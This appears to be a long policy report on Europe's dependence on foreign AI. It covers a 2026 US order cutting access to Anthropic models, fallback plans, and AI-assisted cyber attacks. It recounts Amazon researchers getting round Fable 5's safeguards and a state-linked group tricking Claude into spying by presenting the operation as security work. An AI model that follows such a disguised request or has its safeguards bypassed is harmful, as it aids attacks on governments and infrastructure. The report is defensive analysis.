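3. Their lead makes the companies that own them, and those companies' home countries, rich.
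4. Countries that use the leading models gain more than they pay for them.
5. Europe can succeed in robotics and industrial AI.

If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 60% each, it would be about 8%. But the premises are not independent. For example, a lasting technical lead would make large profits more likely, so multiplying the probabilities gives too low a figure. The fifth premise also concerns the remedy, so if Europe fails in robotics, its position becomes worse than the story suggests.

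Kaltheuner is most persuasive on the second premise. She cites Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier's lead has shrunk to an average of three or four months, from as much as one to two years in 2023 and 2024. The story avoids this problem by assuming that AI progress accelerates sharply and that open-weight models are banned. She points out that such a ban would require China to give up its best means of spreading its technology abroad, and that nobody can recall models already downloaded.

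She is also right that the economic collapse depends on rapid adoption, and the evidence so far favours slower change. Europe's economic ruin requires nearly all of the story's premises, but a hostile service needs only a better model for a few months to break into the Baltic state's hospitals, even if AI companies never make a profit and robots never fill the factories. Her objections therefore weaken the story's last two years much more than its first.

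Kaltheuner's other main complaint is that Europe 2031 describes the consequences of ignoring a real danger in vivid detail but leaves out the consequences of acting on a false one. Europe 2031 calls for Europe to host 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031. Its *Compute Forecast* puts Europe on course for only 3–5%, compared with about 70% for the United States and 15% for China. By Kaltheuner's figures, reaching 15% would mean expanding capacity from about 2 gigawatts to 55, almost doubling it every year for five years. Running all of it continuously would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany used in 2024.

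American cloud companies would build much of this capacity in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier AI. Kaltheuner doubts the guarantee would hold, because in the scenario itself Washington routinely rations AI when it is scarce. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, whom Schaefer interviewed, thinks the plan would create "a false sense of security". Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that few European firms can build data centres on this scale, and that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American-owned ones on its soil. That threat would be effective only if American companies needed those centres for customers elsewhere, because cutting power to centres that mainly served Europeans would mostly hurt Europe.

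Other critics object to what the story leaves out. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Schaefer that copying the American approach would be bad for safety, and that the authors ignored European successes such as the code of practice for large AI models. The authors write that advanced AI could lead to human extinction and argue that Europe needs bargaining power to do anything about it, but their recommendations deal much more with building data centres than with making AI safe.

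The use of fiction to influence policy is also disputed. Pearl (2026), in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, argues that the power of such stories is bad for the world, and notes that an earlier one about white-collar unemployment caused share prices to dip. Kaltheuner describes a similar effect in Europe, where she saw the discussion in closed meetings shift within weeks from achieving sovereignty to getting access to frontier AI at any cost. Her account is anecdotal, but it shows the risk of treating a vivid story as a probable one.

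The authors state that they did most of the work in their free time and took no money from the AI industry. Arq Foundation, the Brussels think tank where Juijn is director of research, paid for items such as the website and translation. They do not name Arq's own funders in that statement, so readers cannot use it to check whether those funders have an interest in the recommendations, though the omission is not evidence of a hidden motive.

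A less obvious problem is that few people produce this literature. The Centre for Future Generations explains in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that Arq grew out of its advanced AI programme. The centre and RAND Europe co-published the 2025 study of Europe and AGI, which Juijn co-wrote. Anton Leicht, who has written separately on AI strategy for countries outside the United States and China, heavily influenced the plot of Europe 2031. Governments should not treat agreement among these works as independent confirmation.

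### Who could tell that a rival was pulling ahead

A government that cannot predict which scenario will occur needs to recognise early which one is unfolding. This requires people who can test frontier models. In Europe, they are spread across the UK's AI Security Institute, its French counterpart and the EU's AI Office.

The EU's rules use a model's training compute as a sign of how risky it is. Gomes and colleagues expect this method to become useless soon, because developers keep getting the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, as one estimate for frontier-scale training suggests, then in two years developers could match a model now at the EU's threshold with 16% of the compute. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but its staff first have to discover what the model can do.

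European states may not get access to advanced AI models before attackers do. Europe 2031 notes that Europe was initially left out of the group that used Mythos to strengthen cyber defences. Juijn told Science|Business that the EU's AI Act depends on American companies wanting to keep their European customers, and that a shortage of compute would weaken this incentive. If a developer left the European market, Europe would lose access to its models, and the AI Office would lose much of its power to demand information about them. Models that a developer never releases are even harder for outsiders to assess.

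People disagree about how well European officials understand AI. Europe 2031 says that data-protection rules bar most European civil servants from using frontier systems and that few of them can code. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Schaefer that this picture is unfair and that Commission staff understand AI well. Both accounts could be partly right, since an official can know the policy issues thoroughly without having watched a current model search a program for flaws. Giving evaluators and security staff regular access to the best models would cost far less than building data centres.

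Gomes and colleagues suggest that the Netherlands appoint a digital minister, who could publish a yearly review of the country's compute, skills, AI purchases and safety incidents. The review would show how exposed the country is. A government would need other signs to judge a rival's capability and intent, and most of those signs also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | What it could mean | Innocent explanation |
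|---|---|---|
| The best model a state can use falls further behind the best known model over several releases | A rival's research is accelerating | The tests have changed |
| Developers keep finished models to themselves for longer | Published scores understate the real lead | Safety testing or a shortage of chips |
| Companies restrict European customers but serve customers at home as usual | A government is using access as a means of pressure | A security problem that affects only some customers |
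| Chinese developers stop publishing their strongest models | China is protecting a lead, and Europe is losing a fallback | The developers want to charge for them |
| Attackers exploit flaws that the defenders' best AI cannot find | The attackers have better AI | Skilled people or an insider found the flaws |

The first sign is the easiest to track, but it may come late because it relies mostly on published models. The last is more direct evidence of a threat, and a small state can check for it. After a break-in at a hospital, the Baltic state's cyber agency could give its best model the hospital's software and see whether it finds the flaw the attackers used. One failure would prove little, but if the model missed the flaws used in several unrelated attacks, the agency should assume that someone has better tools and disconnect the systems it can no longer defend.

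## Losing access to foreign AI and cloud services

When a European state relies on an AI model that runs on a foreign developer's servers, the developer can end its access in minutes without breaking into the state's systems. The developer's home government can order it to do so, as the US government did in June 2026 when it used its export-control powers against two Anthropic models.

### The order of June 2026

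On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a US government directive arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

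The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tested could also write the exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial reason to play down the danger. But if the results are right, the order took a tool away from European defenders and did little to hinder attackers, who could use other models.

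The Commerce Department relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department regularly sends such notices in private letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the legal website Just Security. It had never used one to require a licence for every foreigner, including those from allied countries.

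It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the US Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests it doesn't already have that power. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The essay argues that this is unconvincing, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners exclude machine-readable code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

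Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the order a week later. Even so, the weak legal basis of such an order gives a European ministry little protection. Anthropic obeyed the evening the order was issued, while a challenge has to go through American courts and takes weeks or months.

Access returned in stages, and American defenders regained the stronger model, Mythos 5, before European ones. On 26 June a second letter exempted a list of trusted organisations from the controls on Mythos 5. Anthropic describes them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available worldwide on 1 July. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the US government to expand access to Mythos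 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to new models, computing power for tests, and faster warnings when safeguards fail. None of these commitments gives European governments a right to advance notice of another suspension.

The direct effect on European users was probably small. The two models had been on sale for only three days, and Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* notes that older ones, such as Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, stayed available. An organisation that had spent a year building its work around a model would suffer far more from losing it. The June order is strong evidence of how quickly Washington can act, but it is little guide to the damage a longer cut-off would do.

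### How European governments responded

The European Commission appealed to Washington as a partner. Henna Virkkunen, its commissioner for digital policy, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that the UK asked for an exemption and Washington refused. The UK's AI Security Institute had worked closely with the developer to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but this did not earn the British government special treatment.

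The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, met in Evian, France, that week. President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reports, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. He also led talks on giving "trusted partners" access to the best models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). These partners could be countries or companies, The National (2026) reports; German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he hoped for intensive coordination with Washington.

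There is little sign that any of this shortened the suspension. Anthropic's account of how it ended centres on a new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick's statement refers to his department's own evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. European pressure may have had some effect in private, but governments should not rely on such pressure working.

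On 7 July the European Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) quotes the plan's warning that Europe could remain a user of systems "that others can suddenly switch off". The plan calls for building frontier AI in Europe, which would take years, so it offers little help if access is cut off soon.

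### Other ways to cut or ration access

An order against a named model is the fastest method, but a supplier state has several others.

| Method | Time before it takes effect | What a European state loses |
|---|---|---|
| Order restricting a model | Hours | The named model |
| Sanctions on a person or organisation | Hours to days | Most American digital services, for that target |
| Informal request to a developer | At the next release | Early use of new models |
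| Priority for home customers | Weeks to months | Some of its computing capacity or new chips |
| Limits on chip exports | Months to years | Growth in its own compute |

Sanctions can cut off digital services to a whole country or to a single official. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an American executive order, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026). The council also reports that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under US sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services. A government could similarly sanction a European regulator or prosecutor whose work it disliked. The target's colleagues would still have their email and AI tools, so other states might see little reason to retaliate.

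Washington can also apply pressure without issuing an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June it asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed and called this a short-term step. When a company complies voluntarily, a foreign customer has very little to challenge in court. Washington could make the same kind of request to a cloud provider, which might then delay a European contract or give a customer less capacity.

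Anthropic, a private company, had already rationed Europe's access to AI when it initially left Europe out of the early-access programme for its Mythos model. European users still benefited when an American software company fixed flaws in a product they also used. But nobody in the programme would have checked software that a European ministry had written for itself, so attackers with similar tools could have found its flaws first.

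A shortage can have the same effect as a deliberate restriction. In *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, Dada notes that chips are so scarce that they go first to American buyers with confirmed orders. If computing capacity also ran short, an American cloud company might serve its largest customers at home before a small European state. The state would struggle to tell whether the reason was political or commercial.

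Limits on chip exports act slowly, because chips already in Europe keep working. If a state's compute needs double every year and it receives no new chips, it will have half of what it needs after one year and a quarter after two. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have capped exports of advanced chips country by country. The caps covered many EU member states but not all, so the rule would have divided the EU's single market. It would also have controlled exports of the parameters of advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". A later administration could bring back similar limits.

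### How deep the dependence goes

European users depend on foreign companies for AI models, the cloud services that run them and most of the chips in data centres. Europe hosts only about 5% of the world's AI compute, and American companies own some of that. The French council warns that hosting data and computers in France would not stop an American provider from switching off its services, although it might give France something to bargain with.

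The share of compute is a poor measure of how much a particular ministry or army depends on foreign AI. Many organisations use a model through another company's product and have no contract with the model's developer. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a legal guide, lists internal tools, autonomous agents and automatic routing systems where a restricted model may be in use. A defence ministry could therefore ban its staff from using American chatbots and still rely on an American model inside its logistics software. To find such dependencies, it would have to ask every supplier which models the supplier's products use, where they run and what happens if one becomes unavailable.

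Losing a cloud provider would be much worse than losing an AI model. Staff might be unable to log in, open files or reach backups, and any replacement AI on the same cloud would fail too. The French council thinks a large or lasting cut-off of cloud hosting and office software is unlikely. A ministry should still keep copies of essential records and a separate login system on machines that no single foreign provider controls.

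### Access guarantees

An access guarantee is a commitment, backed by contract, law or leverage, that a state can keep using foreign frontier AI. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute favours this approach because he thinks Europe cannot compete with the American developers. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, he argues for contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin disagrees and thinks Europe must develop and run its own capable models. Dada, a venture investor, wants Europe to do both, with access agreements as insurance in case European developers fail. Her essay's co-authors include Negele and Juijn, so it is not independent of their earlier work on Europe and AGI.

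A contract alone would not have helped in June, because an American company has to obey an American export order whatever it has promised a customer. The customer might get a refund, but it would still lose access to the model. Contracts work better against commercial decisions, such as a developer's choice to retire a model early or serve a larger client first. A ministry can ask for reserved capacity, several months' notice before a model is withdrawn, and the right to take its data and instructions to another supplier.

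An agreement with the US government would be stronger, because the government would be promising not to use its own power. The letter of 26 June is a possible legal model. Tech Policy Press reports that it exempted listed organisations and their foreign employees, which shows that the department can write exceptions for named users. European governments could ask for a standing licence that covers their cyber agencies, hospitals and armed forces before any restriction begins. Washington could still revoke the licence, but it would have to single out those bodies, which would be harder to pass off as a general safety measure.

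A state could also ask a developer to place a copy of a model's parameters in a secure European data centre. If the state controlled the building and the machines, nobody in America could switch the model off remotely. But the parameters themselves are probably a controlled technology, so the US government would have a much better legal case for blocking their delivery than it had for blocking remote use. Developers would also worry that the parameters could be stolen. The copy would be most useful as a reserve for emergencies, and the state would need regular updates because models quickly become outdated.

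Access guarantees are useful against commercial decisions and careless government orders, such as one that cuts off allies by accident. They are much less useful against a government that would deliberately break its promise to coerce Europe. In that case, the guarantee's strength depends on whether Europe has enough bargaining power to impose serious consequences for the breach.

### Several suppliers and open-weight models

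A second American supplier would have been enough in June, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available, but it would not help if Washington restricted all American developers at once. An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this shared risk matters. Suppose the chance of such a restriction is 4% a year, and each supplier also has a separate 1% chance of failing for its own reasons. A ministry with one American supplier then has about a 5% chance of losing its AI each year. Adding a second American supplier reduces this only to just over 4%. Adding a European fallback instead, with its own 1% chance of failure and no way for Washington to switch it off, reduces it to about 0.05%.

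The most practical fallback today is an open-weight model running on European-controlled machines, because no supplier can withdraw a copy that a government has already downloaded. Epoch AI and CEPS estimate that such models lag four to six months behind the leading models, which amounts to roughly five to seven points on Epoch AI's index. That gap should matter little for summarising a file or drafting a letter, but it could matter a lot in cyber defence. Even there, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could match Fable 5 on the particular flaws that prompted the June order, if Anthropic's tests are right.

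This fallback depends on developers continuing to publish strong models. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on commercial companies to do so, and wants several European providers. The French council adds that distrust of open-weight models is growing in Washington, where Congress is discussing a bill that could limit their publication. If all new releases stopped, a government could keep the copies it had, but after a year at the frontier's recent pace, a model that started five points behind would be about 19 points behind.

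Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so security staff have to test them for hidden behaviour before they are used on sensitive work. A model from the French company Mistral avoids some of that risk but is weaker than the leading Chinese ones. A ministry could reasonably use a European model for confidential files and run a Chinese one on an offline machine for less sensitive tasks that need a more capable model.

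Open-weight models also need compute, and it would be wasteful for every ministry to buy its own and leave it idle until an emergency. Governments could instead use publicly funded supercomputers, such as Jupiter in Germany, as a shared reserve. These could run research in normal times and give priority to hospitals and ministries during a cut-off. The operators would need an order of priority set in law beforehand, because otherwise each ministry would claim to be the most urgent user.

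### A ministry that loses its supplier overnight

A hypothetical social affairs ministry receives 8,000 benefit applications every working day, and an American AI model does the first check on each one. Staff can complete up to 10,000 applications a day with the model's help but only 3,000 without it. The ministry also uses the model to translate letters and search its own software for flaws.

The order arrives at 11:21 pm central European time on a Friday, the same time of day as in June. By about 1 am the model has stopped responding. Some of the ministry's tools display an error. Others automatically switch to an older model, which is more dangerous if nobody notices, because the older model may misread forms that the better one read correctly. On Saturday the ministry's technical staff have to find every system that used the missing model, including products from outside suppliers. This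 might take a few hours if they already keep a list, but without one they may still be finding affected systems a week later.

The minister then has to decide which tasks to prioritise. Benefit payments to existing recipients should continue, and may not need the model. New applications from people with no other income come next, while routine translation can wait. The search for software flaws should restart early, because the outage is public and an attacker may guess that the ministry's defences are weaker than usual.

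If the suspension lasts 12 working days, as the one in June did, and the ministry has no fallback, it falls behind by 5,000 applications a day and ends with a backlog of 60,000. Once the model returns, staff can clear 2,000 old applications a day on top of the new ones, so they need another 30 working days to catch up. If the ministry has an open-weight model ready and can complete 6,500 applications a day with it, the backlog reaches only 18,000 and staff clear it in nine working days, so even a model weaker than the American one prevents most of the harm.

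To get that result, the ministry has to adapt its instructions to the second model, test it on real forms and measure its errors before the emergency. A model that wrongly rejects one application in 20 might do more harm than a delay. Staff also need to remember how to process a claim by hand, which they will forget if the model always does the first check.

The cheapest way to test the plan is to switch off the main supplier for a working day. The ministry could do this twice a year, counting how many applications it completes and recording which tools fail unexpectedly. At least one drill should also simulate the loss of the cloud provider, because a fallback that needs the provider's login system will not start. The first drill will probably go badly, but it is much better to discover problems in a planned drill than during a dispute with the United States.

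### Would Washington do it again?

The main reason for doubt is the cost to American companies. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the June restrictions put America's lead in AI at risk. Anthropic had just filed to go public, and bankers thought it could raise $30 billion to $60 billion. Macron warned American developers that nobody would buy models they could lose overnight. During the suspension, the finance scholar Jay Ritter told DW that investors expected the restrictions to end soon, and the order ended within three weeks.

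These costs did not prevent the order. A government that orders a cut-off does not itself lose the sales, and a short cut-off costs even the company fairly little. DW puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $47 billion a year. If a fifth of that came from Europe, losing every European customer for 18 days would cost the company less than $500 million, while losing them for a full year would cost more than $9 billion. Both figures would be higher if customers left for good, as some might. The June suspension affected only two new models, so the immediate loss of sales was probably much smaller than the 18-day figure.

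A long and complete cut-off of American AI therefore looks unlikely outside a severe political crisis. Brief suspensions and delayed access to the newest models are much more likely, because European customers would keep paying for the older ones. The French council fears a lasting change of this kind, with AI turning from a cheap commodity into a scarce resource that a few actors control. OpenAI's limited release in June is consistent with such a change, although concern about cyber attacks could explain it equally well.

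Washington could also gain from threatening a cut-off it would prefer not to carry out, because American companies would lose no sales if Europe gave in. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen points out that AI is becoming so embedded in the economy that a restriction during a diplomatic conflict could do serious damage. The threat will therefore grow stronger as European organisations adopt more AI, unless they also prepare to work without their main supplier. If a ministry knows it can run for a month on a backup system, its government has more time to negotiate.

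## Cyber attacks on infrastructure and government

Even a rival with no control over a state's AI supply can shut down the state's hospitals and power plants by breaking into the computers that run them. AI makes such break-ins faster and cheaper. It also helps defenders find weak points before attackers do, but defenders are no safer until someone repairs them, which usually takes longer than finding them.

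### What AI changes for each side

Attackers typically find a flaw in the target's software, write code to exploit it, enter the network, and move from machine to machine until they find something worth stealing or destroying. Skilled people used to spend days or weeks on this. AI agents can now do much of it, and one operator can run hundreds of them against different targets at once. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, predicts that states with few good hackers will increasingly be able to mount sophisticated operations by giving a small team powerful agents.

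Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own code. A software company has the full source code, which an outsider often lacks, and one repair can protect every customer. But finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes a company that recorded about 80 flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026. With frontier AI tools, it found about 500 a day. These figures are one unnamed company's account. Staff can't ignore the minor flaws, because attackers can combine several of them into a working attack.

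Volunteers who maintain free, open-source software have even less capacity. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their programme for reporting flaws in January 2026 because they could not keep up with the reports, many of them poor and written by AI. ENISA has since heard from industry that the reports have become much better, which leaves maintainers with more real flaws to fix.

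### What the British tests measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how much of a cyber attack AI models can carry out alone. In its main test, a model tries to take over a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. This requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can process up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

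According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of a set of expert-level puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025.

A later version of the same model did better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, which involves industrial control systems, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

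Ten attempts are too few to rank the models reliably, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. It is more significant that models went from never achieving full completion to sometimes achieving it in the roughly two months between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

AISI measures the trend with shorter, self-contained tasks and a time horizon like METR's, but at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. At the 4.7-month rate, a rival with a six-month lead would have a time horizon about 2.4 times as long as the defenders'.

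These tests have few tasks left that are difficult for the best models. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what the models can do. Developers have since released stronger models.

The simulated networks are also easier targets than many real ones because they have no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that Mythos Preview struggled against a hardened, actively defended environment, but AISI's account of its evaluation describes no such test. The institute says only that it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

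Defenders could make a large difference. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, and those chances were independent, an intruder would complete the whole attack unnoticed only about 19% of the time (0.95^32). A model can also start again after failing in a simulation, but on a real network a failed attempt may lead defenders to lock the model out. Many organisations, however, have nobody monitoring their networks. A small town's water company probably resembles AISI's simulation more than a large bank does.

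### How soon other attackers will have these tools

Russia has no frontier AI, so how good its AI-assisted attacks can be depends largely on open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts these models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

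Open-weight models are also cheap. A full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost less than $1,200, though it is the weakest of the four models. The open-weight models' safeguards barely affected the tests.

AISI warns that the short lag may not apply to the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A later test by British and American government evaluators seems to support this warning. The Decoder reports that they found the Chinese model Kimi K3 to be the best open-weight model at offensive cyber tasks, but far behind the leading American models. This result counts against the claim in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) that freely available models have already closed the gap. ENISA's estimate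 looks more plausible. In July 2026, it said that open-weight models may match the frontier models of that time within 9 to 12 months. European defenders would then have until about the middle of 2027 to fix the vulnerabilities that today's best models can find, provided they can use those models themselves. They have already lost part of that time because Europe got access to Mythos late.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

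The clearest case of AI use is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that a group Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state tricked Claude into treating the operation as legitimate security work. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote exploits and extracted data, doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the work without human guidance. The targets included foreign governments and critical infrastructure. Both the estimate and the attribution come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't easily check them. The company had little obvious reason to exaggerate its product's usefulness to spies, although a dramatic account may also advertise the product's abilities.

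Google documented that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was already using an open-source language model against Ukraine in 2025. The group's program sent queries to the model while collecting data from Ukrainian targets. The AI had a much smaller role than in the Claude case.

The attack on Poland's energy system on 29 December 2025 did more physical harm, but nobody has established that AI played an important part in it. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber response teams, describes coordinated attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The attackers aimed only to cause destruction, and they struck during snowstorms and severe cold.

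At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged control equipment and cut the link to the companies that run the local grid. The farms kept producing electricity, and even if all 30 had stopped, the Polish power system would have remained stable. At the large heat and power plant, the attackers tried to erase data across the network, but security software detected and blocked the attempt. There had been signs of an intruder since March, nine months earlier.

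CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed in August that the attackers had shut down the steam turbine and water treatment system of a second heat and power plant, which supplies 50,000 residents. The operators reacted quickly, and their customers did not lose heating. Investigators took more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in.

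Experts have blamed Russian groups for the 2025 cyberattack on Poland's power grid, but they disagree about which group was responsible. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed Static Tundra, a group linked to Russia's FSB security service. The security companies ESET and Dragos instead blamed Sandworm, another Russian group, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid*.

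The attackers did not need AI to get into the wind and solar farms, which had equipment with default passwords and remote access that required only a password. AI may have helped them write some of their tools. CERT Polska found signs of automation in the damage at the farms, but an ordinary script could explain them. The Polish case is therefore weak evidence about AI, but it shows that a hostile group was willing to try to destroy energy equipment in an EU country in midwinter. Better tools would let such a group try this in more places at once.

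### Why the speed of repair matters

A patch is a software update that repairs a flaw. Publishing one also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. ENISA cites industry research which found that attackers can develop an attack that exploits a newly disclosed flaw within 15 minutes.

A simple model with invented numbers shows what this does to a country's exposure. Suppose 10,000 computers in its public services share a serious flaw. The patch comes out on day 0, and half of the computers that still lack it receive it every 30 days. If attackers have a working exploit on day 20, about 6,300 computers are still open to them. The total exposure from then on, counting one open computer for one day as one system-day, is:

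10,000 × 2^(−t/h) × h / ln 2

Here t is the day the exploit appears and h is the half-life, the number of days it takes to patch half of the remaining computers. If the exploit appears before the patch, the total is the exposure from day 0 plus 10,000 system-days for each day between the exploit and the patch.

| When attackers have an exploit | Half-life of 30 days | Half-life of 5 days |
|---|---|---|
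| Day 20 | 273,000 system-days | 4,500 |
| Day 2 | 413,000 | 55,000 |
| 10 days before the patch | 533,000 | 172,000 |

If AI helps attackers produce the exploit on day 2 instead of day 20, exposure rises by about half. Defenders could cancel that increase by cutting the time they take to patch half of the vulnerable systems from 30 days to about 20. Cutting it to five days would reduce exposure to far below its original level.

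Faster patching helps much less when attackers find the flaw first. In the bottom row, 100,000 system-days of exposure occur before a patch exists, so the hospitals and ministries cannot remove them, however much effort they make. A rival with better AI than the defenders would find more flaws before the defenders do.

The model treats every computer as equally valuable, although a few matter far more than the rest. It assumes that organisations patch at a constant rate, but some computers never get a patch because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. If 500 of the 10,000 were unsupported, they alone would add about 180,000 system-days of exposure in the first year. The model also leaves out updates that break something. Exposure does not measure damage, since attackers cannot attack every exposed computer every day, and a single break-in at a power company could do more harm than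 hundreds in offices.

### What governments and operators can do

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (7 July 2026) contains nine key actions, most of them due to start or finish by the end of 2026. The most useful for this problem is a competition to build AI that helps with the whole process of repairing software flaws. The Commission chose this subject because AI's ability to find flaws is improving faster than its ability to fix them, which it says favours attackers. A pilot scheme will also match important open-source projects with sponsors who can lend them skilled people or AI tools. About 80% of the codebases the Commission cites from critical industries contain open-source flaws of high or critical risk.

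Other actions include training for security staff, a platform where operators can test AI tools on simulated infrastructure, and, in 2027, an EU centre for evaluating AI models. The plan is sensible but relies heavily on goodwill. Sponsorship of open-source projects is voluntary, and the Commission's planned guidelines on European access to AI with advanced cyber abilities will place no new obligations on developers. The guidelines will, however, include emergency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access.

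The legal duties come mainly from NIS2, an EU directive that covers 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health and public administration. It requires operators to protect their networks and to prevent incidents or limit their effects. The European Commission now wants operators to plan for more frequent AI-assisted attacks and to patch faster. It also tells member states to write NIS2 into national law and apply it "as a matter of urgency", which implies that some have been slow. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will make manufacturers handle security flaws throughout a product's life, but it does not fully apply until December 2027, and hospitals will keep using equipment bought before then for years.

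#### Faster patching

Many large organisations have a committee that approves changes to important systems. ENISA warns that an automated attack may leave only a few minutes to install a patch, which is too little time for a committee to approve it, so operators of critical services may have to let software install patches automatically. A patch could then break a system people depend on.

If one automatic update in 200 broke a computer, 50 of the 10,000 computers in the example would need attention. In an office, that disruption is minor compared with the benefit of removing some 358,000 system-days of exposure, but it could be unacceptable in an intensive care ward. A hospital could reasonably patch its office computers automatically but require a person to approve each update to medical equipment, keeping that equipment on a separate network until the update is approved.

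#### Network separation

Separating networks limits how far an intruder can go, and it is the best protection for old machines that nobody can patch. Poland's local grid operators usually require wind and solar farms to communicate with them through a restricted link. This made an attacker who broke into a farm less likely to reach the operator's own network.

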